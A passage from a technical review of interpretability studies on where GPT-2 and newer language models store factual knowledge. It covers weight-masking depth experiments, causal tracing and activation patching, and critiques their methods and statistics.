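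The ranges also support limiting the mask to the top half of the layers, though the paper doesn't mention this. That is the only depth at which all eight runs met the strictest limits: a perplexity rise of at least 35 on the target facts, at most 5 on the control facts and at most 1 on text. With the top quarter, at least one run raised control perplexity by 9.5. With the top 75 per cent, at least one run lowered perplexity on the facts it was supposed to suppress. With all the layers, every run raised control perplexity by at least 6.7.

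### How many weights does each mask delete?

The percentages of weights kept make the four masks look more alike than they are, because each percentage is a share of a different total. A block of GPT-2 small has 7,077,888 weights that the mask can delete: 1,769,472 in the attention query, key and value matrices, 589,824 in the attention output matrix, and 2,359,296 in each of the two MLP matrices.

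| Blocks masked | Maskable weights | Share deleted | Weights deleted | Deleted per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 84.9 million | 4.4% | 3.74 million | 311,000 |
| 3–11 | 63.7 million | 2.7% | 1.72 million | 191,000 |
| 6–11 | 42.5 million | 1.4% | 0.59 million | 99,000 |
| 9–11 | 21.2 million | 0.8% | 0.17 million | 57,000 |

The full-depth masks delete 22 times as many weights as the top-quarter masks and achieve about a fifth of the average suppression.

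For these counts, we assume that the percentages refer to the maskable weights. Bayazit and colleagues define sparsity that way for the top half, and we can check this against the weight counts in their diagrams of how masks overlap. The three masks for "communication" delete 422,020, 311,011 and 343,831 weights. These are 0.99, 0.73 and 0.81 per cent of the 42.5 million maskable weights in the top half, which matches the published range of 99.0 to 99.3 per cent kept. Dividing by all the weights in the 12 blocks would halve these shares, and they would no longer match. We can't check the other three depths this way, but the same definition presumably applies.

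### How much do single runs matter?

The average suppression rises steadily as the mask gets narrower, but it depends heavily on a few runs. Without the highest run at each depth, the averages are 98 for the whole stack, 463 for the top 75 per cent, 614 for the top half and 670 for the top quarter. The full-depth average is still by far the lowest, but the gap between the top quarter and the top half shrinks from 315 points to 56, which is small for runs that differ by hundreds or thousands of points.

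The target sets also contribute very unequally to the top-half total. The highest top-half run, at 2,665.1, matches the highest result for "magnitude". The lowest result for "magnitude" in any seed was 1,730.7, so its two runs must make up at least 63 per cent of the top-half total. The other six runs average at most about 430.

It would be much more informative to train all four masks on the same target set with the same seed and check whether suppression rises each time the mask gets narrower. The published averages and extremes don't allow this paired comparison.

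### Do the lower layers hold something that all facts need?

Bayazit and colleagues interpret the table differently. They observe that masking every block can significantly harm what the model should retain, and that masking fewer layers harms control facts less. They take this to confirm that the lower layers may hold representations that other knowledge depends on.

The results for ordinary text fit this well. As the mask gets narrower, the increase in perplexity falls from 1.3 to 1.0, 0.5 and then 0.4. As a share of the undamaged model's perplexity, it falls from 3.4 to 1.1 per cent.

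For control facts, the average change is +11.8 when the mask can reach the whole stack, −1.4 for the top 75 per cent, +0.4 for the top half and +4.2 for the top quarter. If blocks 3 to 5 held something that all facts need, extending the mask from the top half to include them should have increased the damage, but the average fell slightly. The top-quarter masks, which stay furthest from the lower layers, harmed control facts more than the top-half or top-75-per-cent masks did.

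The interpretation might still hold for blocks 0 to 2, since the jump comes when the mask can include them. Niu and colleagues found most of their neurons for ordinary determiner agreement in block 0 of GPT-2 small, so damage to the lowest blocks would plausibly affect every sentence of the form "A crate is a kind of box". But the full-depth masks also delete more than twice as many weights as the masks over blocks 3 to 11, and the number of deletions alone could account for much of the harm.

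Random masks at each depth would help distinguish these explanations, but Bayazit and colleagues report them only for the upper half. Randomly deleting about 0.6 million weights there raised perplexity by 14.6 on control facts and 2.2 on text, averaged over all seven WordNet sets. The learned full-depth masks delete six times as many weights but raise both perplexities slightly less, so their increase of 11.8 on control facts doesn't by itself show that the lower blocks are unusually sensitive.

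High sensitivity wouldn't rule out storage either. Block 1 feeds ten later blocks for every token, so it is hard to delete weights there without affecting unrelated predictions, whether or not block 1 also stores the fact that a cafe is a restaurant.

### A wider search should be able to do at least as well

The strange thing about the full-depth result is that a mask over all 12 blocks can do everything that a mask over the top three can do. It only has to leave blocks 0 to 8 alone. Let $L_k$ be the lowest total loss that any mask over the top $k$ blocks can reach. Every mask allowed for a smaller $k$ is also allowed for a larger one, so

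$$L_{12} \le L_9 \le L_6 \le L_3$$

The sparsity loss doesn't change this order. It is an average over the maskable weights, so the same deletions add less to it when more weights are maskable. Deleting 170,000 weights removes 0.8 per cent of the weights in three blocks but only 0.2 per cent of those in twelve.

The best full-depth mask must therefore be at least as good, by the training objective, as the best top-quarter mask. But the full-depth masks that training found were worse on average in every column of the results. Those columns report perplexity on selected checkpoints, not training loss, but the gap is large. Most likely, training failed to find good masks that we know exist, so the low suppression at full depth is poor evidence about where GPT-2 keeps facts.

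The set-up gives several reasons to expect a harder search, one being that training starts from a much more badly damaged model. At the initial 45 per cent chance of deletion, the first draw would remove about 38 million weights from the full stack, compared with 9.6 million from the top three blocks. Training then has to repair that damage before it can separate target facts from control facts. Bayazit and colleagues gave their larger models more steps (50,000 for medium and large, 60,000 for XL), but they list only 40,000 for GPT-2 small and mention no extra training for the wider masks.

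Another reason is the pressure to keep the mask small. Differentiating the sparsity loss with respect to one weight's trainable number $l_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\,(\lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}})}{\partial l_i} = \frac{\lambda_4}{|\theta|}\,\sigma(l_i)\big(1-\sigma(l_i)\big)$$

where $|\theta|$ is the number of maskable weights. With four times as many weights, the push on each one towards staying in the model is a quarter as strong. The other losses aren't divided in this way, so the same $\lambda_4$ means something different at each depth. This could explain why the share of deleted weights grows from 0.8 to 4.4 per cent as the mask gets wider. Increasing $\lambda_4$ in proportion to $|\theta|$ would be a simple way to test it.

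Training settings can certainly change the results this much. In a separate test, Bayazit and colleagues varied only the initial chance of deletion, with two runs for each value:

| Initial chance of deletion | Weights kept | Target facts | Control facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.5% | +332.1 (119.5 to 544.6) | +3.7 |
| 0.45 | 99.5% | +1,287.8 (80.0 to 2,495.6) | +0.9 |
| 0.50 | 99.4% | +939.1 (59.9 to 1,818.2) | −0.2 |
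| 0.75 | 98.9% | +13,043.1 (4.6 to 26,081.5) | −1.9 |

The averages for the different starting chances differ by a factor of 39, while those for the four depths differ by a factor of five. Two runs per starting chance are too few to establish which is best, and a higher one evidently doesn't always hurt. But if one training setting can have so large an effect, we shouldn't attribute the differences between depths to where facts are stored without ruling out the training procedure as the cause.

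### Where in the upper half do the masks delete weights?

In the main experiments, the mask could delete weights anywhere in blocks 6 to 11. Bayazit and colleagues report that it deletes the largest share of weights in blocks 6 and 11. The table shows their published densities averaged over nine masks, three seeds for each of three target sets ("communication", "location" and "representation"). The last two columns combine the matrices, weighting each by its size.

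| Block | Queries, keys and values | Attention output | MLP, first matrix | MLP, second matrix | Whole block | Share of all deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 30% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 9 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 10% |
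| 11 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 21% |

Blocks 6 and 11 account for half of the deletions. Blocks 6 to 8, in the middle of GPT-2's depth, account for 59 per cent. So when the mask may reach the lower layers, the deletions aren't concentrated in the top quarter, even though the other experiment shows that deletions there are enough. The search deletes weights that it didn't need to delete, so a deleted weight isn't necessarily indispensable.

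The peak at block 6 is hard to interpret because block 6 is also the lowest block the mask can reach. Block 6 may contain weights that matter especially for category facts, or the search may favour the earliest available block because a change there can affect everything the later blocks compute. The masks over blocks 3 to 11 could help to distinguish these explanations, since their densest block would be block 3 if the boundary caused the peak and still block 6 if the block's own weights did. However, Bayazit and colleagues give densities only for the upper-half masks.

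They also emphasise attention, and the densest matrices are attention matrices in block 6. Over the whole upper half, though, attention has a third of the maskable weights and about 37 per cent of the deletions, so the preference is slight. It is much stronger for certain heads. In five of the six masks they plot by head, head 9 (counting from 0) is the densest in block 6. One mask for "representation" deletes 21 per cent of that head's query, key and value weights, but only 1.6 per cent of weights overall. In block 11, heads 0 and 8 lose between 3.0 and 5.7 per cent of their query, key and value weights, while no other head loses more than 1.3 per cent.

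The same heads recur for different target sets, so they probably perform a function that GPT-2 uses for many prompts of this kind. In blocks 6 and 11, the masks also delete more from the value matrix than from the query and key matrices. Queries and keys determine which earlier positions a head reads, and values determine what it takes from them. The deletions may therefore partly interfere with how information about "cafe" reaches the last token.

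No mask removes a complete row or column of a matrix, so the search removes individual connections without switching off any neuron. This is another difference from the knowledge-neuron experiments on BERT.

### Do different seeds find the same weights?

Repeated searches mostly don't converge on the same set of weights, although they should if a fact depended on one particular set. Bayazit and colleagues compared masks from three seeds for each of the same three target sets. Of the weights in at least one mask, between 3.5 and 3.8 per cent were in all three. For "communication", this was 34,156 of 897,914 weights. The overlap was highest, at 7 to 13 per cent, in the attention matrices of the last block.

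This overlap is low but far above chance, so the searches do favour certain weights. Three random masks of the same sizes would share only about 25 weights, or about 60 if they also matched the density of each matrix.

But those weights don't seem to be specific to the facts. When Bayazit and colleagues compared masks trained with the same seed for three different target sets, the overlap averaged 3.6 per cent (ranging from 2.7 to 4.1), almost the same as for masks trained on the same facts with different seeds. Sharing a seed might increase the overlap for reasons unrelated to the facts, so a fairer baseline would be different facts with different seeds. As the results stand, though, knowing which facts a mask suppresses doesn't help to predict which weights it contains.

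They then combined the masks and deleted the resulting sets of weights:

| Weights deleted | Weights kept | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 98.8% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Everything in any of three masks | 96.9% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| Weights in at least two masks | 99.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Weights in all three masks | 99.9% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

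The paper prints these same figures for both masks of the same facts from three seeds and masks of different facts from one seed. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree to the decimal place in every column, so one table is probably a copy of the other. The main text also says that combining seeds increased suppression sixfold and raised control perplexity by 30 to 40, whereas the table gives a factor of 5.2 and an increase of 44.9. The exact sizes of these effects are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern is clear enough to interpret.

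Deleting only the weights that all three masks share hardly suppresses the targets, so those weights don't account for the effect on their own. They number only about 48,000 on average, yet deleting them harms the model's handling of ordinary text more than deleting a complete mask of roughly half a million weights. The other deletions in each mask must offset some of that damage. A mask's deletions seem to work in combination, so we can't treat each weight as a separate piece of the fact.

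A test by Bayazit and colleagues supports this. They restored deleted weights at random, in steps of 0.1 per cent of the maskable total, and perplexity on the control facts and text rose before returning to normal. They attribute the rise to slight overfitting of the mask to the maintenance losses. Deleting more weights at random, in steps of 0.5 per cent, did little to restore the target facts. So the suppression is fairly robust, but the low side effects depend on the exact combination of deletions. This is another reason not to read much into small differences in control-fact perplexity between the four depths.

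Neuron masks agree more from seed to seed, with an overlap of 34 to 44 per cent. Deleting the neurons that three such masks share raises perplexity by 63.9 on target facts, 3.5 on control facts and 2.4 on text. That is a sixth of the suppression from a single neuron mask, so the shared neurons account for more of the effect here, but still not most of it. Neuron masks also concentrate on the boundary blocks. They remove 17 to 26 per cent of the inputs to the query, key and value matrices in block 6 and 11 to 18 per cent in block 11, compared with at most about 5 per cent in the blocks between.

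### The masks that nobody trained

All four masks in the depth experiment include blocks 9 to 11, so the search could always delete weights near the output. The experiment shows that deleting those weights is enough to suppress these category facts. It doesn't measure how well deleting weights only in the lower or middle blocks would suppress them.

Suppressing a fact by changing the top layers is also weak evidence that the fact is stored there. If block 5 adds something that favours "restaurant", a change to block 11 can cancel that contribution before it reaches the output head, and perplexity will rise just as it would if the association had been in block 11.

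Other research on masks doesn't necessarily fill this gap, because it often has a different aim. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Zhao and colleagues trained one set of binary masks per task on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and got results comparable to fine-tuning. They wanted to select weights that make an encoder good at a new task. The best layers to mask for that purpose would be those where selecting weights most improves, say, sentence classification, and these needn't be the layers that supply a stored fact. Bayazit and colleagues use this work for a narrower decision, citing it for finding no advantage in masking components such as the embeddings for general tasks.

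A better test of depth would train separate masks on blocks 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8 and 9 to 11. Each mask would have the same 21.2 million maskable weights, the same sparsity pressure per weight and the same initial damage. Each would also need its own random baseline, and the comparison would use the same number of deletions for every mask. If only the masks on the upper blocks could suppress the target facts without harming control facts, that would be evidence that the layers differ, although the difference could still be in how easily a fact can be isolated. If masks on blocks 3 to 5 worked as well as those on blocks 9 to 11, the case for the top layers would be much weaker.

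A check that needs less compute would start the full-depth search from a finished top-quarter mask, with a very low chance of deletion in the other nine blocks. If the search kept the strong suppression and low side effects, the earlier poor full-depth result would clearly be a failure of training. One could then see whether the search added deletions in the lower blocks.

Such tests would also need to cover models larger than GPT-2 small. Bayazit and colleagues applied the 50 per cent rule to the medium, large and XL models but did not report a comparison of depths for any of them. In XL, which has 48 blocks, the rule excludes blocks 0 to 23 from the search.

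## What do interventions on GPT-2's activations show?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the MLPs with the largest effect on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. These MLPs are in the lower half of the model, which Bayazit and colleagues excluded from their search. Together, the tracing results and later experiments suggest that recall takes several steps. MLPs in the lower and middle blocks add information about the subject, and the upper blocks pick out the answer and pass it to the output, so disturbing either part can keep the model from stating the fact.

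The exact layers are less certain because the results depend on how experimenters corrupt the prompt, how many layers they restore at once, and what kind of fact they test.

### Causal tracing on one prompt

Causal tracing runs GPT-2 XL three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter saves the residual stream at every token and layer, and notes the probability of "Seattle".
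2. In the corrupted run, he adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the model can still tell that it should name a city, but it has lost much of the information about which one.
3. In the restored run, he adds the same noise, but at one token and one layer he replaces the vector with the one saved from the clean run. All later computation continues from there.

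If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Suppose the probability is 0.40 in the clean run, 0.05 in the run with noise, and 0.25 in the third run, which keeps the noise but restores one clean vector. The total effect is then 0.35 and the indirect effect is 0.20, so restoring this vector recovers 57 per cent of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring a clean vector helps.

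Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows the main indirect effects. The figure for attention at the last token of the prompt comes from the probabilities in their appendix.

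| Restored activation | Token | Peak layer | Indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | not given | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the prompt | 32 | 8.0 points | 43% |

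(The appendix gives a lower figure for the first row, equivalent to 6.5 points. That figure matches the MLP result almost exactly, so it may be a copying error.) The shares don't add up to 100%, because restoring an early step can also repair the later ones.

The late effect at the prompt's last token was expected, since restoring the final vector there recovers the original answer by definition. The effect at "Needle" is more informative because it occurs about a third of the way through the layers, several tokens before the model has to predict the city's name.

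"Layer 17" refers to a window of layers. Restoring a single MLP generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time, from four layers below the named layer to five above it. The MLP peak therefore covers blocks 13 to 22, in the lower half of GPT-2 XL, and the late attention peak covers blocks 28 to 37, in the upper half.

Restoring a clean vector at "Needle" could help because the vector already contains "Seattle", or it may only identify the subject as the Space Needle, which would let later blocks retrieve the city. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, so identifying the subject isn't enough without further processing by the MLPs. Clean vectors from higher layers kept most of their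 effect, which suggests that the MLPs had already added the information the rest of the model needed.

This comparison is slightly uneven, because restoring a vector early leaves more MLPs to freeze than restoring it late. But it also leaves more attention layers to freeze, and freezing attention outputs produced no similar change between lower and higher layers. The test is good evidence that the middle MLPs do something important at the subject's position.

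The average map hides a lot of variation between facts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". When Meng and colleagues chose the best MLP window separately for each fact, the average probability of the answer rose to 23.6 per cent, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best fixed location. Choosing the maximum for each fact inflates the average somewhat, but the gap suggests that the decisive location varies between facts.

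They also applied integrated gradients, the method used to search for knowledge neurons in BERT, to the activations for some of the same prompts. The maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLPs. This is another reason the BERT search and causal tracing could point to different layers even if the two models worked the same way.

### How much of the peak comes from the method?

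Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with different settings. Their main concern was that noisy token vectors are unlike those the model was trained on, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the missing fact.

To corrupt the prompt without noise, they replaced the subject with another of the same length. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", an ordinary prompt with its own correct answer, Kyoto. They collected 145 such pairs from the data of Meng and colleagues and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across several window sizes, the highest effect was two to five times larger with noise than with replacement.

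The results may differ partly because the two methods remove different information. Noise obscures everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a famous building. Replacing the tower with a temple preserves that information and changes only what distinguishes the two. The corrupted prompt also makes GPT-2 favour "Kyoto", so the restored MLPs have to overcome a competing answer.

Zhang and Nanda found more direct evidence that noise causes damage, using a task that doesn't involve stored facts. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and a group of attention heads near the top copies the name. On normal prompts, these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made the heads switch to "John", but they otherwise behaved normally. Adding noise to the second "John" instead made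 the heads divide their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

They then restored the heads whose output determines which name the copying heads avoid. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, this brought performance back to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, so the noise had evidently disrupted something else as well.

However, Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, and noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks. When GPT-J added and subtracted numbers, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

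The measure of success also affects which token appears important. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Kyoto", which measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. For each combination, the table gives the summed effect of restoring MLPs at the last subject token, divided by the effect at the middle subject tokens.

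| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

In experiments that used noise and measured the logit difference, the middle tokens of the subject had more effect than the last one. The last subject token's special role therefore depends considerably on measuring probability instead.

Restoring several layers at once also raised the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a whole window of layers with the summed effects of restoring each layer alone. They corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as Meng and colleagues did. Joint restoration gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

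The softmax function can produce a gap like this on its own. Suppose two MLPs each add 2 to the logit of an answer with a probability of 0.1 per cent. Restoring either one raises the probability to 0.7 per cent, so the separate gains add up to about 1.3 percentage points. Restoring both raises it to 5.2 per cent, a gain of 5.1 points. But windows typically gave higher peaks with the logit difference too, so the softmax can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring neighbouring layers together keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, or that the layers jointly perform a step that none could perform alone.

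These objections mostly concern the height of the peak. When the experimenters used noise, its position was much the same, between layers 15 and 17, whether they intervened on one, five or ten layers. So GPT-2 XL's middle MLPs probably contribute to recall at the subject's position, but the contribution is spread over many layers, more widely than the original maps suggest.

### From the subject to the output

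Causal tracing shows where restoring a clean activation helps, but not how the information gets from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces this route by blocking parts of the computation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, it uses about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

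They cut individual attention connections between tokens. An attention head computes a score for every earlier position and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Setting a position's score to $-\infty$ makes its weight zero, so the head can't read from that position. Information may already have moved between the tokens in an earlier layer, so they blocked each connection in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at once.

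Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Stopping it from attending to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, regardless of their order in the sentence. The last token apparently already has information about the relation by the time it attends to the subject.

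Geva and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the subject's vector at its last token and took the 50 highest-scoring words. To judge these words automatically, they measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to almost 50 per cent. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

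The attributes rate is a loose measure of knowledge. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so a vector can evidently encode the right region of the world without encoding the right facts. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, so part of the rise may come from the lens.

To find the source of these words, Geva and colleagues set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at that token to zero for ten layers in a row, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing early MLP outputs reduced the rate by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent. The vectors of the subject's tokens couldn't have supplied most of the words alone, since their average had an attributes rate of only 4.1 per cent.

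Geva and colleagues place this enrichment of the subject lower than Meng and colleagues did, in early MLPs as well as middle ones. The effect of intervening on early MLPs probably includes some general damage to the model, since, as Zhang and Nanda point out, the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task.

The last step is to extract one attribute from many. Geva and colleagues decoded what each attention sublayer added at the last token and checked whether the top word was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, mostly in the upper layers, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLPs. When attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000th, and the attention output put it first, so the extraction isn't simple copying.

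Extraction also depends on the enrichment of the subject's vector. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention sublayers an early version of that vector, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

A result from Geva and colleagues suggests that the upper half of GPT-2 XL holds some subject-specific associations of its own, rather than only transporting facts stored in lower blocks. An attention head's value and output matrices together determine what it adds after reading a given vector. Geva and colleagues translated the product of these matrices into a table from input words to output words. In 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, some head's table listed the correct answer among the top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. These pairings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The calculation is approximate, because the heads normally read enriched vectors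 rather than raw token vectors.

### Capital cities in GPT-2 medium

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe another route, in which an upper MLP produces the answer at the last token. They gave GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, one country's capital as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. When they applied the logit lens at the last token, the top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards.

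The MLP in block 19 made the change by adding a vector to the residual stream, and the sum decoded as "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and used it to replace the MLP outputs in blocks 18 to 23 on unrelated prompts. These prompts repeated a few random words and the name of a country so that the model would predict the country next. When the country was China, the model's prediction changed to "Beijing".

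Across all the countries tested, the insertion moved the correct capital from roughly 10th to 3rd place and made it the top word in 21.3 per cent of cases. It had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, which Merullo and colleagues attribute partly to capitals that GPT-2 medium had never learned well. Occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

A vector that turns Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing represents something like "capital of", and can't contain either fact. What links each country to its own capital must come from elsewhere, most likely from training having arranged the vectors for countries and cities so that the same vector leads from each country to its capital. If so, part of each fact is in the embedding tables, where none of Bayazit and colleagues' masks could delete it.

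Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other, like countries and capitals. "A cafe is a restaurant" doesn't express such a relation, because many things are restaurants. The category facts in the masking study therefore probably don't depend on this kind of vector arithmetic.

When the prompt stated Poland's capital, the lens showed "Warsaw" from layer 16, without "Poland" appearing first. Merullo and colleagues also removed MLPs from several models, working from the top layer down. The models soon failed at questions that required stored knowledge, but performed much better when they could copy the answer from the prompt. This is good evidence that upper MLPs help to produce stored facts. But every removal started at the top, so the experiment, like the masking study, doesn't show how the models would perform if they lost only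 their lower MLPs.

### Memorised idioms

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022), Haviv, Cohen and colleagues used idioms to study the question. A model that completes "make a mountain out of a" with "molehill" has almost certainly memorised the phrase, because the meanings of the earlier words don't suggest that ending. From several collections of idioms, they kept 814 whose last word was hard to guess from part of the phrase. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of them correctly and GPT-2 large 392.

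Haviv and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the correct word through the layers. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 blocks, the word's rank improved until about layer 20, while its probability stayed below 10 per cent. Its probability then rose steeply, to over 60 per cent at the output. They call these two phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting. They saw the same phases for facts that the models completed correctly, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French".

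They conclude that the early layers store and retrieve memorised phrases. The lens alone wouldn't be enough to support this, since a word can reach a high rank at layer 20 for many reasons. But they also report that setting MLP neurons to zero impaired recall when the neurons were in the early layers and had no effect when they were in the upper ones. The impairment is unsurprising, because damage to early layers affects everything above them. The lack of effect in the upper layers is harder to explain if the MLPs there store the phrase.

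It also seems to conflict with the capital-city result, where removing the upper MLPs greatly harmed performance. But the interventions differ, because Merullo and colleagues removed entire MLPs in several layers. The tasks also differ. Completing an idiom means continuing a familiar sequence of words, while answering a question about Poland means selecting one property of a country. "Early" is also relative, since candidate promotion in GPT-2 large continues until just over halfway through the layers.

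### Why disturbing either part hides the fact

Middle-layer enrichment and upper-layer extraction are compatible because they are successive steps, like the MLP and the copying head in the invented cafe example. To put numbers on this, suppose the MLPs add a feature for "Seattle" with strength $e$ at the position of "Needle", and attention passes a share $c$ of it to the last token. The increase in the logit of "Seattle" is then

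$$\Delta z = c \times e$$

Without this contribution, let the probability of "Seattle" be 0.5 per cent. With $e = 5$ and $c = 1$, it rises to 43 per cent. If an experimenter halves $e$ by damaging the MLPs, the probability falls to 5.8 per cent. If he halves $c$ by damaging the attention heads, it also falls to 5.8 per cent. The output alone can't tell him which step he has damaged. (If another route can supply the answer, the loss will be smaller in both cases.)

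This helps to explain the masks in GPT-2 XL. In causal tracing, the MLP window with the largest effect covers blocks 13 to 22, where the masks couldn't delete anything, while the strongest attention window covers blocks 28 to 37, where they could. A mask could therefore suppress a fact by disrupting its extraction without affecting the enrichment of the subject. It could also delete actual associations, since many of the heads whose weights pair subjects with answers are also in the upper half of the model.

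In GPT-2 small, windows at the same relative depth would cover roughly blocks 3 to 5 for the MLPs and 7 to 9 for attention. The upper-half mask starts at block 6, so it would again miss the enrichment and include the extraction. This projection is rough because Meng and colleagues found the same general pattern in GPT-2 medium and large, but with peaks at different layers. They also used facts about named entities, and a common noun like "cafe" may need less enrichment than a two-word name like "Space Needle".

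*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) treats GPT-2 medium as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the flow of information between them. It looks for a subgraph, or circuit, that can express a type of fact, and applies the logit lens to each node's output to see what the node contributes. It then compares the circuit on its own with the whole model by counting how often the correct answer is among the top ten words.

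If the three-step account is right, it is more natural to describe recall with a subgraph than with a single layer. But top-ten accuracy is a lenient test, because an answer in tenth place counts as much as one in first. A subgraph that passes is enough to produce the fact approximately, though other parts of the model may be able to do so too.

### Newer models have their peaks at different depths

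Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, recently measured how much three newer models depend on the MLPs in each part of the stack. They set the outputs of all MLPs in a window of neighbouring layers to zero, moved the window through the model and recorded the loss of confidence in the answer $a$:

$$\Delta(w) = \log P_S(a) - \log P_W(a)$$

Here $P_S$ is the probability from the intact model and $P_W$ is the probability with window $w$ switched off. With natural logarithms, a fall from 50 to 5 per cent gives a score of 2.3. The table shows the highest-scoring windows alongside the causal tracing result for GPT-2 XL.

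| Model | Blocks | Window with the largest MLP effect | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 13–22 | 27–48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–18 | 38–59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 12–18 | 43–68% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 20–26 | 63–84% |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable. Meng and colleagues restored MLPs at one token of a damaged prompt, which shows what is enough to bring back part of the answer. Ryu and colleagues instead removed MLPs from a working model to show what it needs. Zhang and Nanda's concern about unnatural activations also applies to removal, because consecutive MLPs are never silenced during training.

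Llama and Mistral have the same number of blocks and a very similar design, and Ryu and colleagues tested them in the same way, but their windows don't overlap. The position of the peak must therefore depend on more than the number of blocks, and each model's training is an obvious candidate. Mistral's window is well into the upper half of its blocks, so a result from one decoder is weak evidence of where another depends most on its MLPs.

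A high score doesn't mean the window contains correct knowledge. Ryu and colleagues wanted a signal to warn of false statements while a model writes, and they found unusually high scores more often for invented details than for accurate text. These MLPs are also important when the model confidently names the wrong country.

The peak for Qwen was more diffuse than the others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) offers a possible reason. It reports that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention. Ryu and colleagues, however, found that MLPs were more strongly connected with factual answers than attention was. The two studies used different interventions, which may explain their disagreement about Qwen, just as noise and replacement gave different results in GPT-2 XL.

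## Can several sets of layers supply the same fact?

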